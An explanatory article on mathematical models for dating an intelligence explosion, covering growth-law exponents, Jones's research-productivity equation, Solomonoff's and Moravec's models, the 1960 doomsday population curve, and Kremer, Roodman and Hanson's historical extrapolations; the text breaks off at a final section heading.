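# When an intelligence explosion would happen: growth models, capability gaps and the dates they give

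## What a date for an intelligence explosion depends on

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI's contribution to AI research makes AI capability grow at an increasing rate. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Vinge's *Technological Singularity* quotes Good's view that people would more likely than not build such a machine within the twentieth century.

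Since then computer scientists, economists and forecasters have tried to derive dates by turning the argument into equations. Their answers depend mainly on how far they assume AI must still improve before it matches or surpasses human researchers, and on how they assume the rate of progress responds when the supply of research talent, human or artificial, increases. Good's argument specifies neither. He wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that it may not if each new idea is harder to find than the last, or if some scarce input, such as computing power for experiments, holds back the whole process.

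### Three dates that share a name

In an interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord lists 14 common mistakes, one of which is using the same words to forecast very different things. With intelligence explosions, people confuse at least three dates.

The earliest date is when AI starts to speed up AI research noticeably, and it has probably passed. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, the summary of a paper by 22 researchers, cites a figure from the AI company Anthropic that AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. Anthropic measured this itself, and the share of work done by AI doesn't show how much faster research is going. If the remaining 74% limits the pace, research may be going only a little faster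 than before.

Another date is when AI reaches a stated human level. For AI research, Cunningham and colleagues define this level as AI being able, on its own, to make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at equal cost. They add that humans may keep doing a job for some time after AI could do it, because of regulation or because firms adopt new methods slowly. The date therefore depends on whether the forecaster means when AI could do the work or when it actually does it.

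The remaining date is the moment when, in some models, the curve for technology or capability goes to infinity. Mathematicians call this a singularity, but Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists nine senses of "technological singularity" in the literature. One of them is infinite progress in finite time, which he notes few people, if any, find plausible.

These events need not follow one another at fixed intervals, and some may never happen. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the example of AI that makes research ten times faster without changing the shape of the progress curve. Society would then live through a decade of progress every year, which might cause trouble, but there would be no singularity at any date. Definitions also differ. GovAI uses "intelligence explosion" for years of progress compressed into months or less, while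 Cunningham and colleagues reserve the phrase for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. A forecast of GovAI's event could therefore come true even if the event Cunningham and colleagues define never occurs.

### The growth law

Many of the models rest on one equation, or reduce to it after some algebra:

dA/dt = kA^p

A is the level of technology or capability, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent p, the growth exponent, determines how strongly the level already reached feeds back into the speed. (Ord writes this exponent as r, and Sandberg as φ.)

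When A doubles, the speed dA/dt is multiplied by 2^p. With p = 1 the speed also doubles, so A keeps growing by the same percentage each year, which is exponential growth. With p = 0.5 the speed rises by only 41%, less than A did, so percentage growth falls. With p = 1.5 the speed rises by 183%, so percentage growth rises by 41%, and it rises again with each further doubling.

That last case ends in a singularity, and a short calculation gives its date. At level A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/(kA^p). Adding up these times from a starting level of 1 all the way to infinity gives the total wait, T:

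T = ∫ dA/(kA^p), from A = 1 to A = ∞, which equals 1/((p − 1)k) when p is above 1.

When p is 1 or less the sum has no finite value and the curve never gets to infinity. When p is above 1 the later gains come so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. Take k = 1 per year, which means that A starts out growing at a rate of 100% a year:

| Growth exponent p | First doubling of A | Each later doubling, compared with the one before | Singularity |
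|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.9 months | 41% longer | never |
| 1 | 8.3 months | the same | never |
| 1.1 | 8.0 months | 7% shorter | after 10 years |
| 1.5 | 7.0 months | 29% shorter | after 2 years |

The constant k matters just as much to the date, since halving it doubles every wait in the last column. If A starts at a level other than 1, the formula still works with A's initial proportional growth rate in place of k. Under this growth law, the singularity date therefore depends on two numbers, A's current proportional growth rate and p.

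The growth rate is the easier of the two to measure. After one year A is 2.72 if p is 1 and 2.87 if p is 1.1, a difference that would be hard to detect with any real measure of AI progress. After ten years A is about 22,000 in the first case and has gone to infinity in the second. Ord points out that these models are extremely sensitive to small differences close to the borderline, and that existing measures of AI capability are rough and noisy. He also shows that the power law is a choice, and that other formulas allow growth faster than exponential without a singularity.

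### Where the exponent comes from

The growth law does not explain why p should have one value and not another. For that, most recent modellers borrow from the economics of ideas. In growth models of the early 1990s the percentage growth of technology was proportional to the number of researchers. This had an awkward consequence. As populations grew, so would the number of researchers, and economic growth should have become faster and faster through the twentieth century, which it did not. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed a modified model to fit the record. His equation, in the form that writers on AI now use, is:

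dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

The rate at which technology improves depends on the amount of research labour (L), how productive each researcher is (δ), and how much people have already discovered (A). How this rate changes depends mostly on two exponents.

The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only 1.41 if λ = 0.5, because some researchers duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way. Economists call this effect "stepping on toes".

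β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out ("fishing out"). With β = 0, past discoveries help so much that a fixed group of researchers can keep technology growing by the same percentage for ever. With β between 0 and 1, past discoveries still help, but not enough to keep up the percentage. Above 1 they are a hindrance, and the same group makes smaller absolute gains as time goes on.

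For any β above zero, a fixed number of human researchers cannot sustain exponential growth. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, shows that when λ is 1, the research workforce has to keep growing, and the long-run growth rate of technology is proportional to the growth rate of the population. More generally, technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of the workforce. If λ/β were 0.5, a research workforce growing 4% a year would produce technology growth of 2% a year.

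Human populations grow slowly and do not grow faster because somebody has found a better algorithm. AI labour is different, and this is where Good's loop enters the equation. Suppose that AI can already do research as well as a person, and let A stand for computational efficiency, the amount of AI work that one unit of computing power yields. With a stock of computing power C, the amount of AI research labour is

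L = C × A

since an algorithm that needs half the computing power lets twice as many AI researchers run on the same chips. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, δC^λ is a constant, and the result is the growth law again with exponent p = 1 + λ − β. p is above 1 when λ is larger than β, that is, when λ/β is above 1.

Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. Doubling efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers, who together do 1.52 times as much useful research. Each further percentage point of improvement also becomes 1.32 times as hard. Because research increases more than difficulty, percentage growth rises by about 15%. If β is 0.8 instead, difficulty rises by a factor of 1.74, so growth falls by about 13% with each doubling. The process then slows down even though AI does all of the research and every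 improvement produces more AI researchers. Good's argument therefore holds only if λ exceeds β, which is an empirical question.

The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research and written r. It is the number of times the technology level doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Much of the debate over AI that improves AI is about whether r is above or below 1, and the measured values are too close to 1 to settle it. But r alone does not determine a date. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.5 and p is 1.2. Halving both λ and β leaves r at 1.5 but lowers p to 1.1, which doubles the wait for the singularity for the same k.

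Ord points out that because A measures efficiency, the model describes an explosion in the quantity of AI labour, and each AI researcher is no cleverer at the end than at the start. He treats the result as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent. That seems right, but the calculation also assumes that only research labour limits progress, which biases the result upward.

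### The capability gap

The step L = C × A holds only once AI can do all of a human researcher's job, so the singularity date is counted from that moment. To get a calendar year, a forecaster has to add the time it takes to get there. The remaining distance is the capability gap, measured from a starting level of AI to a stated target, such as replacing all human AI researchers.

A capability gap can help date an intelligence explosion only if it is measured to a defined target, and Ord's list of mistakes includes extrapolating trends with no clear finish line. The target also has to be fairly exact, because AI that matches human researchers at any price may arrive well before AI that matches them at equal cost, and only the cheaper kind adds much to the supply of research labour.

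Choosing a unit for intelligence is the harder problem. People disagree about what intelligence is, and Ord also points out a problem that gets less attention. Even if everyone could rank AI systems from least to most capable, it would still be unclear what numbers to give them. For example, chess programs have improved roughly linearly over the years on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for chess. But Elo is logarithmic, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a player of fixed strength. Whether a program was "halfway" to some target in a given year depends on the scale, and neither scale is obviously the natural one.

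Some modellers measure the gap between current AI and the target capability in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a gap of a factor of 1,000 takes three years to close. Justifying the factor of 1,000 is the hard part. Ord doubts that more effective compute must eventually close the gap, because even with unlimited effective compute, current kinds of AI might remain weak at tasks where nobody has a clear way to rate the output.

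Others use the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. This measure is closer to real work. But the horizon can become infinite without much else changing, because that would mean only that the system never fails at the kinds of task in the test. Such a system might still learn slowly or lack originality, and a research job requires more than the test covers.

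### Why anyone uses an equation that runs to infinity

Sandberg describes work by some growth theorists that rules out any growth law leading to infinite knowledge at a finite date, and any law under which knowledge began from nothing at a finite date in the past. If knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its own pth power, only p = 1 passes both tests, so growth would have to be exponential. Sandberg objects that no one should expect such a simplified model to hold forever. It can fit the present and the near future well and fail later.

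Ord agrees, and is not sure that anyone in the field believes capability will become infinite. He compares this to exponential growth, which accurately describes the early spread of many things, though they all level off eventually. A model that predicts a singularity may also fit for a while, until the process reaches a physical limit or runs short of some input. The model must stop being accurate by the date it gives for the singularity.

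That date can still be informative. With p = 1.5 and k = 1 per year, A passes 10,000 after 1.98 years, so if some ceiling stopped all progress at that level, the forecast of two years would be wrong by about a week. With p = 1.1, A reaches 10,000 after six years, so the singularity date of ten years is a poor guide to when that happens. The steeper curve would require very fast development, though. Its last doubling before 10,000 takes three days, during which AI systems would have to find the improvements, build them into a successor and put the successor to work.

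## Solomonoff and Moravec: computers that speed up computer research

The simplest model of an intelligence explosion is a sum. Suppose that doubling the speed of computers takes two years of design work, and that AI systems as able as human designers take over that work. They run on the computers they design, so after the first doubling they think twice as fast and finish the next two years' work in one. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and so on:

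2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

After n doublings, 4/2^n years remain until the speed becomes infinite. After ten, computers are 1,024 times as fast and 34 hours remain. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), quotes this series from a 1996 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and calls the process a speed explosion. He distinguishes it from Good's argument because the designers become faster without becoming more intelligent. The two processes could happen together. If each generation were also 10% more intelligent than the last, speed and intelligence would both pass every finite level within the four years, or at least reach the limits of physics.

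Chalmers credits the speed argument to Ray Solomonoff, who attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting on AI and in 1960 invented algorithmic probability, a mathematical theory of prediction, as Grace Solomonoff recounts in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* (2026). But his equations describe a growing number of machine researchers, and they give a date for the intelligence explosion.

### Solomonoff's infinity point

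Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, attributed progress in computer science to at most several thousand creative scientists and engineers, so 10,000 machines of human ability would roughly match them. He guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 such machines would have cost $100 billion. Computing costs were halving about every four years. After ten halvings, or 40 years, the same 10,000 machines would cost about $100 million, so his model started in 2025.

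From that point he followed c, the size of the computer-science community, human and artificial together, and x, the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. R is the yearly spending on machine researchers, as a fraction of the $100 million that would buy the equivalent of the human community at starting prices.

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

In the first equation, the community grows each year by the number of machines that year's money buys. In the second, the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set the constant of proportionality, A, to (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, so that the human community alone would keep halving the price every four years. A community twice as large would halve it every two years.

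Dividing the first equation by the second removes time, and integrating the result gives Rx = A(c² − 1)/2 + R. Putting this back into the first equation leaves an equation in c alone:

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

When c is large the squared term outweighs everything else, and the result is the growth law with p = 2. Any positive spending, however small, therefore leads to a singularity. Solomonoff calculated the wait for three levels of spending:

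| Yearly spending | R | Wait for infinity | Date, counted from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1 | 4.6 years | 2029 |
| $10 million | 0.1 | 11.1 years | 2036 |
| $1 million | 0.01 | 21.5 years | 2046 |

Solomonoff settled on spending of $10 million a year, which puts the "infinity point" about 11 years after the start. Cutting the spending a hundredfold delays it by only 17 years, because the price of a machine keeps falling in the meantime. Solving his equation exactly gives waits about a tenth of a year shorter.

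With $10 million a year, the community takes 5.3 years to double and 9.8 years to grow tenfold. It reaches 100 times its original size after 10.9 years, and the equations make it infinite six weeks later. Solomonoff thought that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, so he forecast only that the community would grow by a factor of at least 100 in those 11 years. Even this is a strong claim, because the price of computing would be halving every two weeks by the time the community was 100 times its original size.

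The constant spending is an odd assumption, since successful machine researchers would attract more money. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives the example of a chip that costs $2 an hour to run and does knowledge work that might earn $20 or even $200 an hour. Its owner would buy more chips. Higher spending would shorten the time between the model's starting point and the infinity, but Solomonoff dated that starting point by the price of hardware alone. Sandberg notes that the model implicitly starts when machines reach near-human intelligence, so the software has to be ready by then too.

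Solomonoff revised two of his inputs in an afterthought to the paper. The hardware for a human-level machine might cost 3 to 10 times as much as he had guessed, which would delay the start by 6 to 13 years at his rate of price decline. But he thought he had also overestimated, by at least as large a factor, the size of machine needed to match the whole community. Human scientists share ideas mostly by talking, whereas every part of one large machine could access every other part in full detail. A machine n times as large would therefore produce much more than n times as much science.

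In Jones's equation this amounts to a λ above 1, whereas researchers duplicating one another's work would put it below 1. Adding up researchers at all is also questionable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises a standard model in which enough first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. This objection applies less to Solomonoff's model, because his machines have human ability from the start. But his equations don't predict when such machines will exist, which is the hardest part of the forecast.

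### Moravec: how knowledge becomes speed

The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), left out money and the number of machines and asked how knowledge turns into computer speed. He wrote W for the world's knowledge and V for the speed of computers, and started from the link

V = exp(W)

which means that each equal addition to knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor. He then tried three assumptions about who produces the knowledge:

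| Source of new knowledge | Equation | Speed over time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, at a steady pace | dW/dt = 1 | V = exp(t) | exponential growth, as in Moore's law |
| Computers only | dW/dt = V | V = −1/t | singularity at t = 0 |
| Humans and computers | dW/dt = 1 + V | V = 1/(exp(−t) − 1) | singularity at t = 0 |

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In the last two rows, time runs from negative values up to zero, so t = −1 is one unit of time before the singularity.

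Moravec considered the last row the most realistic. In it, human researchers carry on as before and computers gradually overtake them. He chose his units so that speed V = 1 when computers contribute as much as people, which makes the time left until the singularity ln(1 + 1/V). If speed doubles every two years without help from computers, one unit of time is 2.9 years. The singularity is then 13 years away when computers contribute 1% as much as people, seven years away when they contribute 10% as much, and two years away when they contribute equally. Seven years before the singularity, progress is only 10% faster than with humans alone, which would be easy to miss in the data.

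The link is exponential because the gains from separate innovations multiply. Suppose a better algorithm halves the computation a task needs, a better chip layout gets twice the computation from the same number of circuits, and a better circuit technology fits twice as many circuits into the same space. Together they make the computer eight times as fast, and n innovations of this kind make it 2^n times as fast. Moravec called the assumption "surely too optimistic". New knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect, and searching through a growing body of knowledge may take more computation.

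He therefore weakened the link between V and W to see when the singularity would disappear. It remains if V is the exponential of the square root of W, or even of its fourth root. It also remains if V = W², which Moravec explained by supposing that the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge. If knowledge starts at zero, W then equals tan(t), which goes to infinity at t = π/2, or about 1.57. If V = W, growth is only exponential, so knowledge never becomes infinite and has reached 3.8 at t = 1.57.

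In all these versions W grows at a rate proportional to research effort, so W measures the total effort so far, and r, the returns to research, follows from the link between V and W. If V = W², each doubling of total effort doubles speed twice, so r is 2. If V = W, r is 1, which is the borderline. If V = exp(W), each doubling of total effort brings more doublings of speed than the one before, so r rises without limit.

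Moravec found the region between V = W and V = W² hard to analyse. Sandberg analyses part of it. If knowledge grows at a rate of W(1 + ln W), it grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date, whereas a rate of W(1 + (ln W)²) leads to a singularity. A few decades of measurements of computers couldn't distinguish these two formulas, because logarithms grow so slowly.

### What Moore's law has required

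In both Solomonoff's second equation and Moravec's exponential link, a research community of constant size improves computing by the same percentage every year forever. In Jones's equation, this means β = 0, so new ideas never become harder to find. This assumption can be tested against the history of chips.

The evidence is against the assumption that research productivity stays constant. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In an earlier version of the paper, they added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, then divided it by the wage of highly skilled workers to estimate how many researchers the money could have hired. This number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while chip density kept growing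 at about 35% a year. If research productivity had stayed constant, density would have been doubling about every six weeks by 2014.

The size of the rise depends on which research spending you count. It is eightfold on the narrowest measure of the industry and about 350-fold for Intel and AMD alone. The larger figure doesn't represent the industry well, because Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. Research productivity falls on every measure, though.

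One reply is that there was never a natural reason to expect steady percentage growth. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary on the paper, points out that 25 doublings since the early 1970s had made chips about 32 million times as dense. The next doubling adds as much density as all the earlier ones combined, so it would be expected to take more people. This is a fair objection to the word "harder", but it does not support Solomonoff's assumption that a community of constant size would produce a constant percentage rate of growth.

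Still, the figures don't remove the singularity. If the number of researchers grows by 6.8% a year and density by 35%, Jones's formula gives an r of about 5 (35 divided by 6.8). That rules out Moravec's exponential link but is far above the borderline of V = W. Solomonoff's equations can be rerun with ideas becoming harder to find at the rate Bloom and colleagues measured, by replacing the second equation with d(ln x)/dt = Acx^(−β) and setting β to 0.19, the value that goes with an r of 5 if λ is 1. With $10 million a year, this delays the infinity only from 11 years to about 14.5.

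This result is probably too favourable to the singularity. Research spending pays for laboratories and equipment as well as people, and machine researchers would directly increase only the labour. Computers were also helping chip designers throughout the period. Counting that help as research effort would make the total effort rise by more than 18-fold, so r would be lower. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the paper behind GovAI's summary, mentions better chips powering better design tools as an older example of a feedback loop. Chip density also differs from computing power per dollar, which Solomonoff's x measures.

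Manufacturing is a more direct obstacle. A new chip spends months in a factory after the designers finish, and running the designers faster does not speed up the factory. If every round of the halving series included three months of manufacturing, ten doublings would take six and a half years instead of four, and there would be no singularity, because every round would take at least three months. Solomonoff's two-week halvings would be impossible unless the improvements came from something other than new chips.

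Engineers have shortened parts of this cycle. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) lists automatic design checking from the 1980s, tools from the 2010s that generate related chip designs, and recent AI agents that propose, repair and verify designs. According to the paper, the agents have not yet been shown to deliver working chips. It also warns against using a single figure for how much faster hardware development has become, because the chips' complexity and the standards they must meet have changed too.

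### The milestones and the record

Solomonoff also made a forecast that does not depend on the equations. He described seven milestones, labelled A to G, beginning with the Dartmouth meeting, and estimated the gaps between them. He thought Milestone B, a general theory of problem solving, could take from 1 to 50 years from 1985, with 2 to 25 years much more likely. The dates below use the 2-to-25-year range and count "a few years" as three.

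| Milestone | Solomonoff's estimate | Likely years | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: general theory of problem solving | 2 to 25 years from 1985 | 1987–2010 | no generally accepted theory |
| C: machine that can usefully work on improving itself | as little as 5 or 10 years after B | 1992–2020 | reached in a limited form |
| D: machine that can read and use almost any English text | as little as 5 or 10 years after B | 1992–2020 | largely reached |
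| E: near-human problem solving in chosen fields | a few years after C and D | 1995–2023 | depends on the field and the standard |
| F: capacity near that of the computer-science community | about ten years after E | 2005–2033 | not reached |
| G: many times that capacity | up to 11 years after the 2025 starting point | by 2036 | not yet due |

Solomonoff's dates have held up better than his order of milestones. He called Milestone B, a general theory of problem solving, the most critical bottleneck and expected the others to follow from it. Language models can now read almost any English text, but they learned to do so by training on huge quantities of writing, without such a theory. He correctly argued that a machine should learn the shades of meaning in English from context, as people do, because programming them all by hand would be too arduous.

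For Milestone C, Solomonoff asked only for a machine that could *usefully* work on self-improvement. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* concludes that AI is already helping to improve AI in some form, citing AI companies' reports that their own AI has sped up their research. This evidence is self-reported, and there is no agreed way to measure how far AI research has been automated. Even so, AI seems to have passed the milestone as Solomonoff worded it, probably a few years after the end of the range of dates he thought likely.

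The equations apply only after Milestone E, which requires a machine to have near-human ability in the fields it was designed for. Solomonoff's examples of such fields were mathematics, science and industrial applications. AI systems arguably meet this standard in parts of mathematics and programming. The case is weaker for AI research as a whole, since people still did or closely supervised most of Anthropic's research in August 2026.

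The 2025 start was the weakest of his dates because it was based only on the price of hardware. If that price had halved every two years, the pace at which chip density actually doubled, $100 million would have bought his 10,000 machines in 2005. In 2010, Chalmers judged that software was the main bottleneck and that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms. Yudkowsky's 1996 essay also relied on hardware trends and put the singularity no later than 2021, but by 2010 he no longer endorsed that estimate.

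## Dates extrapolated from the history of population and output

Solomonoff and Moravec began with assumptions about how well computers would do research. Other researchers have tried to estimate a date from history alone, by fitting a growth law to centuries or millennia of data on population or economic output and extending the curve to see when it reaches infinity. This method requires no estimate of the gap between AI and humans, and its best-known early example was not about AI.

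### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois collected 24 estimates of world population, going back to the time of Christ, and fitted this formula to them:

N = (1.79 × 10^11) / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. The typical error was about 7%. As t approaches 2026.87, the denominator goes to zero and the population goes to infinity. They therefore named Friday 13 November 2026 as doomsday, give or take five and a half years. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, takes the choice of Friday the 13th as a sign that they were joking.

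The formula in "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" is the growth law with a p of about 2.01. The percentage growth rate is almost proportional to the size of the population, so each doubling takes about half as long as the one before. The paper attributes this to people's ability, unlike most animals, to communicate and form coalitions, which makes a larger population better at overcoming its environment. According to its calculations, Charlemagne could have used the same method to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

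For decades the real population was ahead of the curve. Umpleby published an article in *Science* in 1987 with the title "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming*, notes that this was still true in 1994. *End of the world in 2026* puts the departure from the curve at around 2000. The table compares the formula with rounded United Nations estimates:

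| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 1 October 2026 | 1,400 | 8.3 |

Population growth began to fall short of the rate the formula requires long before 2000. According to Roodman, growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. The formula requires more than 2.1% from about 1980 onwards, and 14% by 2020. The real population stayed above the curve until the mid-1990s only because it was already above it when growth began to fall short.

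Population growth slowed because births fell from 5.0 per woman in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), the technical paper behind Roodman's article, cites a common explanation from the economist Oded Galor. As technology improves, employers want more educated workers, so parents have fewer children and invest more in each. Von Foerster's group had assumed that a more capable population would keep growing faster, but greater capability was now slowing growth for the first time.

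The curve also fits the distant past badly, implying that there was one human being 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko refitted the data up to 2023 and found that population followed a hyperbola, the type of curve used in 1960, only from about 1700. The hyperbola fitted to that part of the record reaches a singularity in 2030.

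### Kremer: more people, more inventors

The economist Michael Kremer gave an economic reason for the hyperbola in 1993, building on work by the demographer Ronald Lee. Kremer's argument combines a theory of invention with Thomas Malthus's idea that food supply limits population.

Suppose each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. The percentage growth of technology, A, is then proportional to the population, L:

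dA/dt = gAL

Output, Y, depends on technology and on the number of workers. Since the amount of land is fixed, doubling the workers less than doubles output:

Y = A L^α, with α below 1

Finally, suppose that population rises whenever people have more than they need to live on, until output per person is back at a subsistence level, m. Setting Y/L equal to m gives the population that a given level of technology can support:

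L = (A/m)^(1/(1−α))

If α is 2/3, for example, 1% better technology supports about 3% more people. In general the population grows at 1/(1 − α) times the percentage rate of technology, which is gL. Multiplying by L turns the percentage rate into an absolute one:

dL/dt = (g/(1 − α)) L²

This is the growth law with p = 2, almost exactly the exponent von Foerster's group had found. Kremer fitted a population series running from a million years ago to 1960 and estimated p at 2.22, with a standard error of 0.11.

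The first equation assumes that ideas never get harder to find (β = 0 in Jones's equation). There can still be a singularity if they do. With α at 2/3 and λ at 1, p is 2 − β/3, so it stays above 1 as long as β is below 3. The limit on β is this high because each improvement in technology supports so many more potential inventors.

Whether growth reaches infinity at a finite date depends on the form of the equations. In Lee's model, population and technology also accelerate each other, but they grow as an exponential of an exponential. This growth can become arbitrarily fast, but both quantities remain finite at every date.

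### Roodman's model of economic output

Roodman used output instead of population because he thought it a better measure of the capacity to innovate. His preferred data on gross world product (the total output of the world economy) run from 10,000 BCE, when he puts it at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, to 2019, when it was $73.6 trillion. The first figure is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year.

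Without its random part, his equation is

dY/dt = sY^(1+B) + δY

The first term is the growth law, with p = 1 + B, and the second allows for depreciation. Roodman added random shocks at every moment. A shock changes the size of the economy, which changes its later growth, so an epidemic in the Stone Age might delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. He chose the parameters that made the historical data most probable, then calculated the distribution of dates at which output would go to infinity.

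His preferred estimate of p is 1.55. When the model starts from the 2019 economy, the median explosion year is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. This range is for the median and doesn't allow for the equation being wrong. Within the model, the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* highlights a less extreme result, a 50% chance that the world economy will be growing at 30% a year or more by 2043.

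Different data give different dates:

| Data used | p | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|
| Output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 (preferred) | 1.55 | 2047 |
| The same, stopping in 2000 | 1.60 | 2031 |
| Output from 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 1.63 | 2041 |
| Output from 1 million BCE, annual figures after 1950 | 1.52 | 2060 |
| Population from 10,000 BCE | about 1.5 | 2175 |

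The results in the first two rows are the strongest reasons to doubt the date. Adding data from 2000 to 2019 moved the projected explosion back by 16 years, so it came only three years closer over those 19 years. When Roodman fitted the model to output per person, the median path exploded by 6600 BCE.

He also tested the model by fitting it to the data before a given year and comparing the next figure with its predictions. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of those predictions, while the four figures since 1990 were all low relative to them. If the model were right, the errors would be scattered at random. These runs in one direction suggest that it is missing something about both the industrial revolution and the recent past.

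With p = 1.55 and an explosion 28 years after 2019, the growth law implies that the economy should have been growing at about 6.5% a year in 2019. But output doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average of only 3.7% a year. With the same p and the actual growth rate, the explosion moves to about 2068.

Even that assumes growth will start accelerating again. *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (2015) finds that world output followed a hyperbola from the year 1000 until about 1955 and has since grown roughly exponentially. If growth is now exponential, extrapolating it gives no date for a singularity. Roodman thinks the slowdown could be permanent or a pause of a century or so, and that we can't tell which from the historical record.

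Other fits are just as sensitive to the choice of period. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports that growth from about 0 to 500 CE implies a singularity between 1700 and 2000, growth from 500 to 1000 CE implies one around 2100, and growth from 1300 to 1950 implies one in the later twentieth century.

### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson looked at much the same history and saw a few long periods of steady exponential growth, separated by jumps to a faster rate. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, used estimates of world output since 2 million BC, and the figures here come from his revision of May 2000. His preferred model has three modes:

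| Mode | Doubling time of output | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

The last row looks odd because the world economy has been doubling only about every 15 years. Hanson combined an old mode x and a new mode y with the formula (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), in which a larger value of a makes the switch more sudden. His fit gave a = 2.4 for the change to farming and a = 0.094 for the change to industry. On this reading, farming largely replaced hunting, whereas industry and farming helped each other, and the world was still in the middle of the change to industry in 2000.

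Hanson assumed that the next growth mode would speed up growth by about as much as earlier ones had. Output doubled about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these ratios gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the next mode.

The date is much less certain. If each growth mode multiplied total output by a similar factor before giving way to the next, the industrial mode should have ended in 1976 or 1996. Hanson therefore tried counting only the growth that occurred while each mode was dominant, which gave 2067 or 2075. Comparing industry with the growth of animal brains before humans gave 2120. His alternative model, a simple sum of four exponentials, gave 2032, 2066 or 2162, and one date that had already passed.

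Hanson checked what his method would have predicted from data ending in 1900. It gave an industrial doubling time of 6.4 years, which was almost exactly right, but put the mid-point of the transition in 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that the method is better at predicting growth rates than dates. In the final version of the paper, Hanson (2000) wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century, with a doubling time of days instead of years.

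The choice of growth law can change the date by more than half a century for the same data. On Hanson's series, the best-fitting hyperbola reaches infinity in 2004, whereas his preferred growth modes put the next jump between 2067 and 2120 and never reach infinity. The hyperbola's average error was 10%, compared with 1.7% for the three modes, but the modes have more adjustable parameters and so should fit better. Johansen and Sornette (2000), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, found both population and output consistent with a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years.

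These dates also refer to different events. A singularity in 2047 would require growth to rise over the preceding decades, but in Hanson's model there might be almost no warning. In one example, the new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises the growth rate by only 6% of its previous value. By 2047 the economy is growing by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years.

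### Was growth accelerating before industry?

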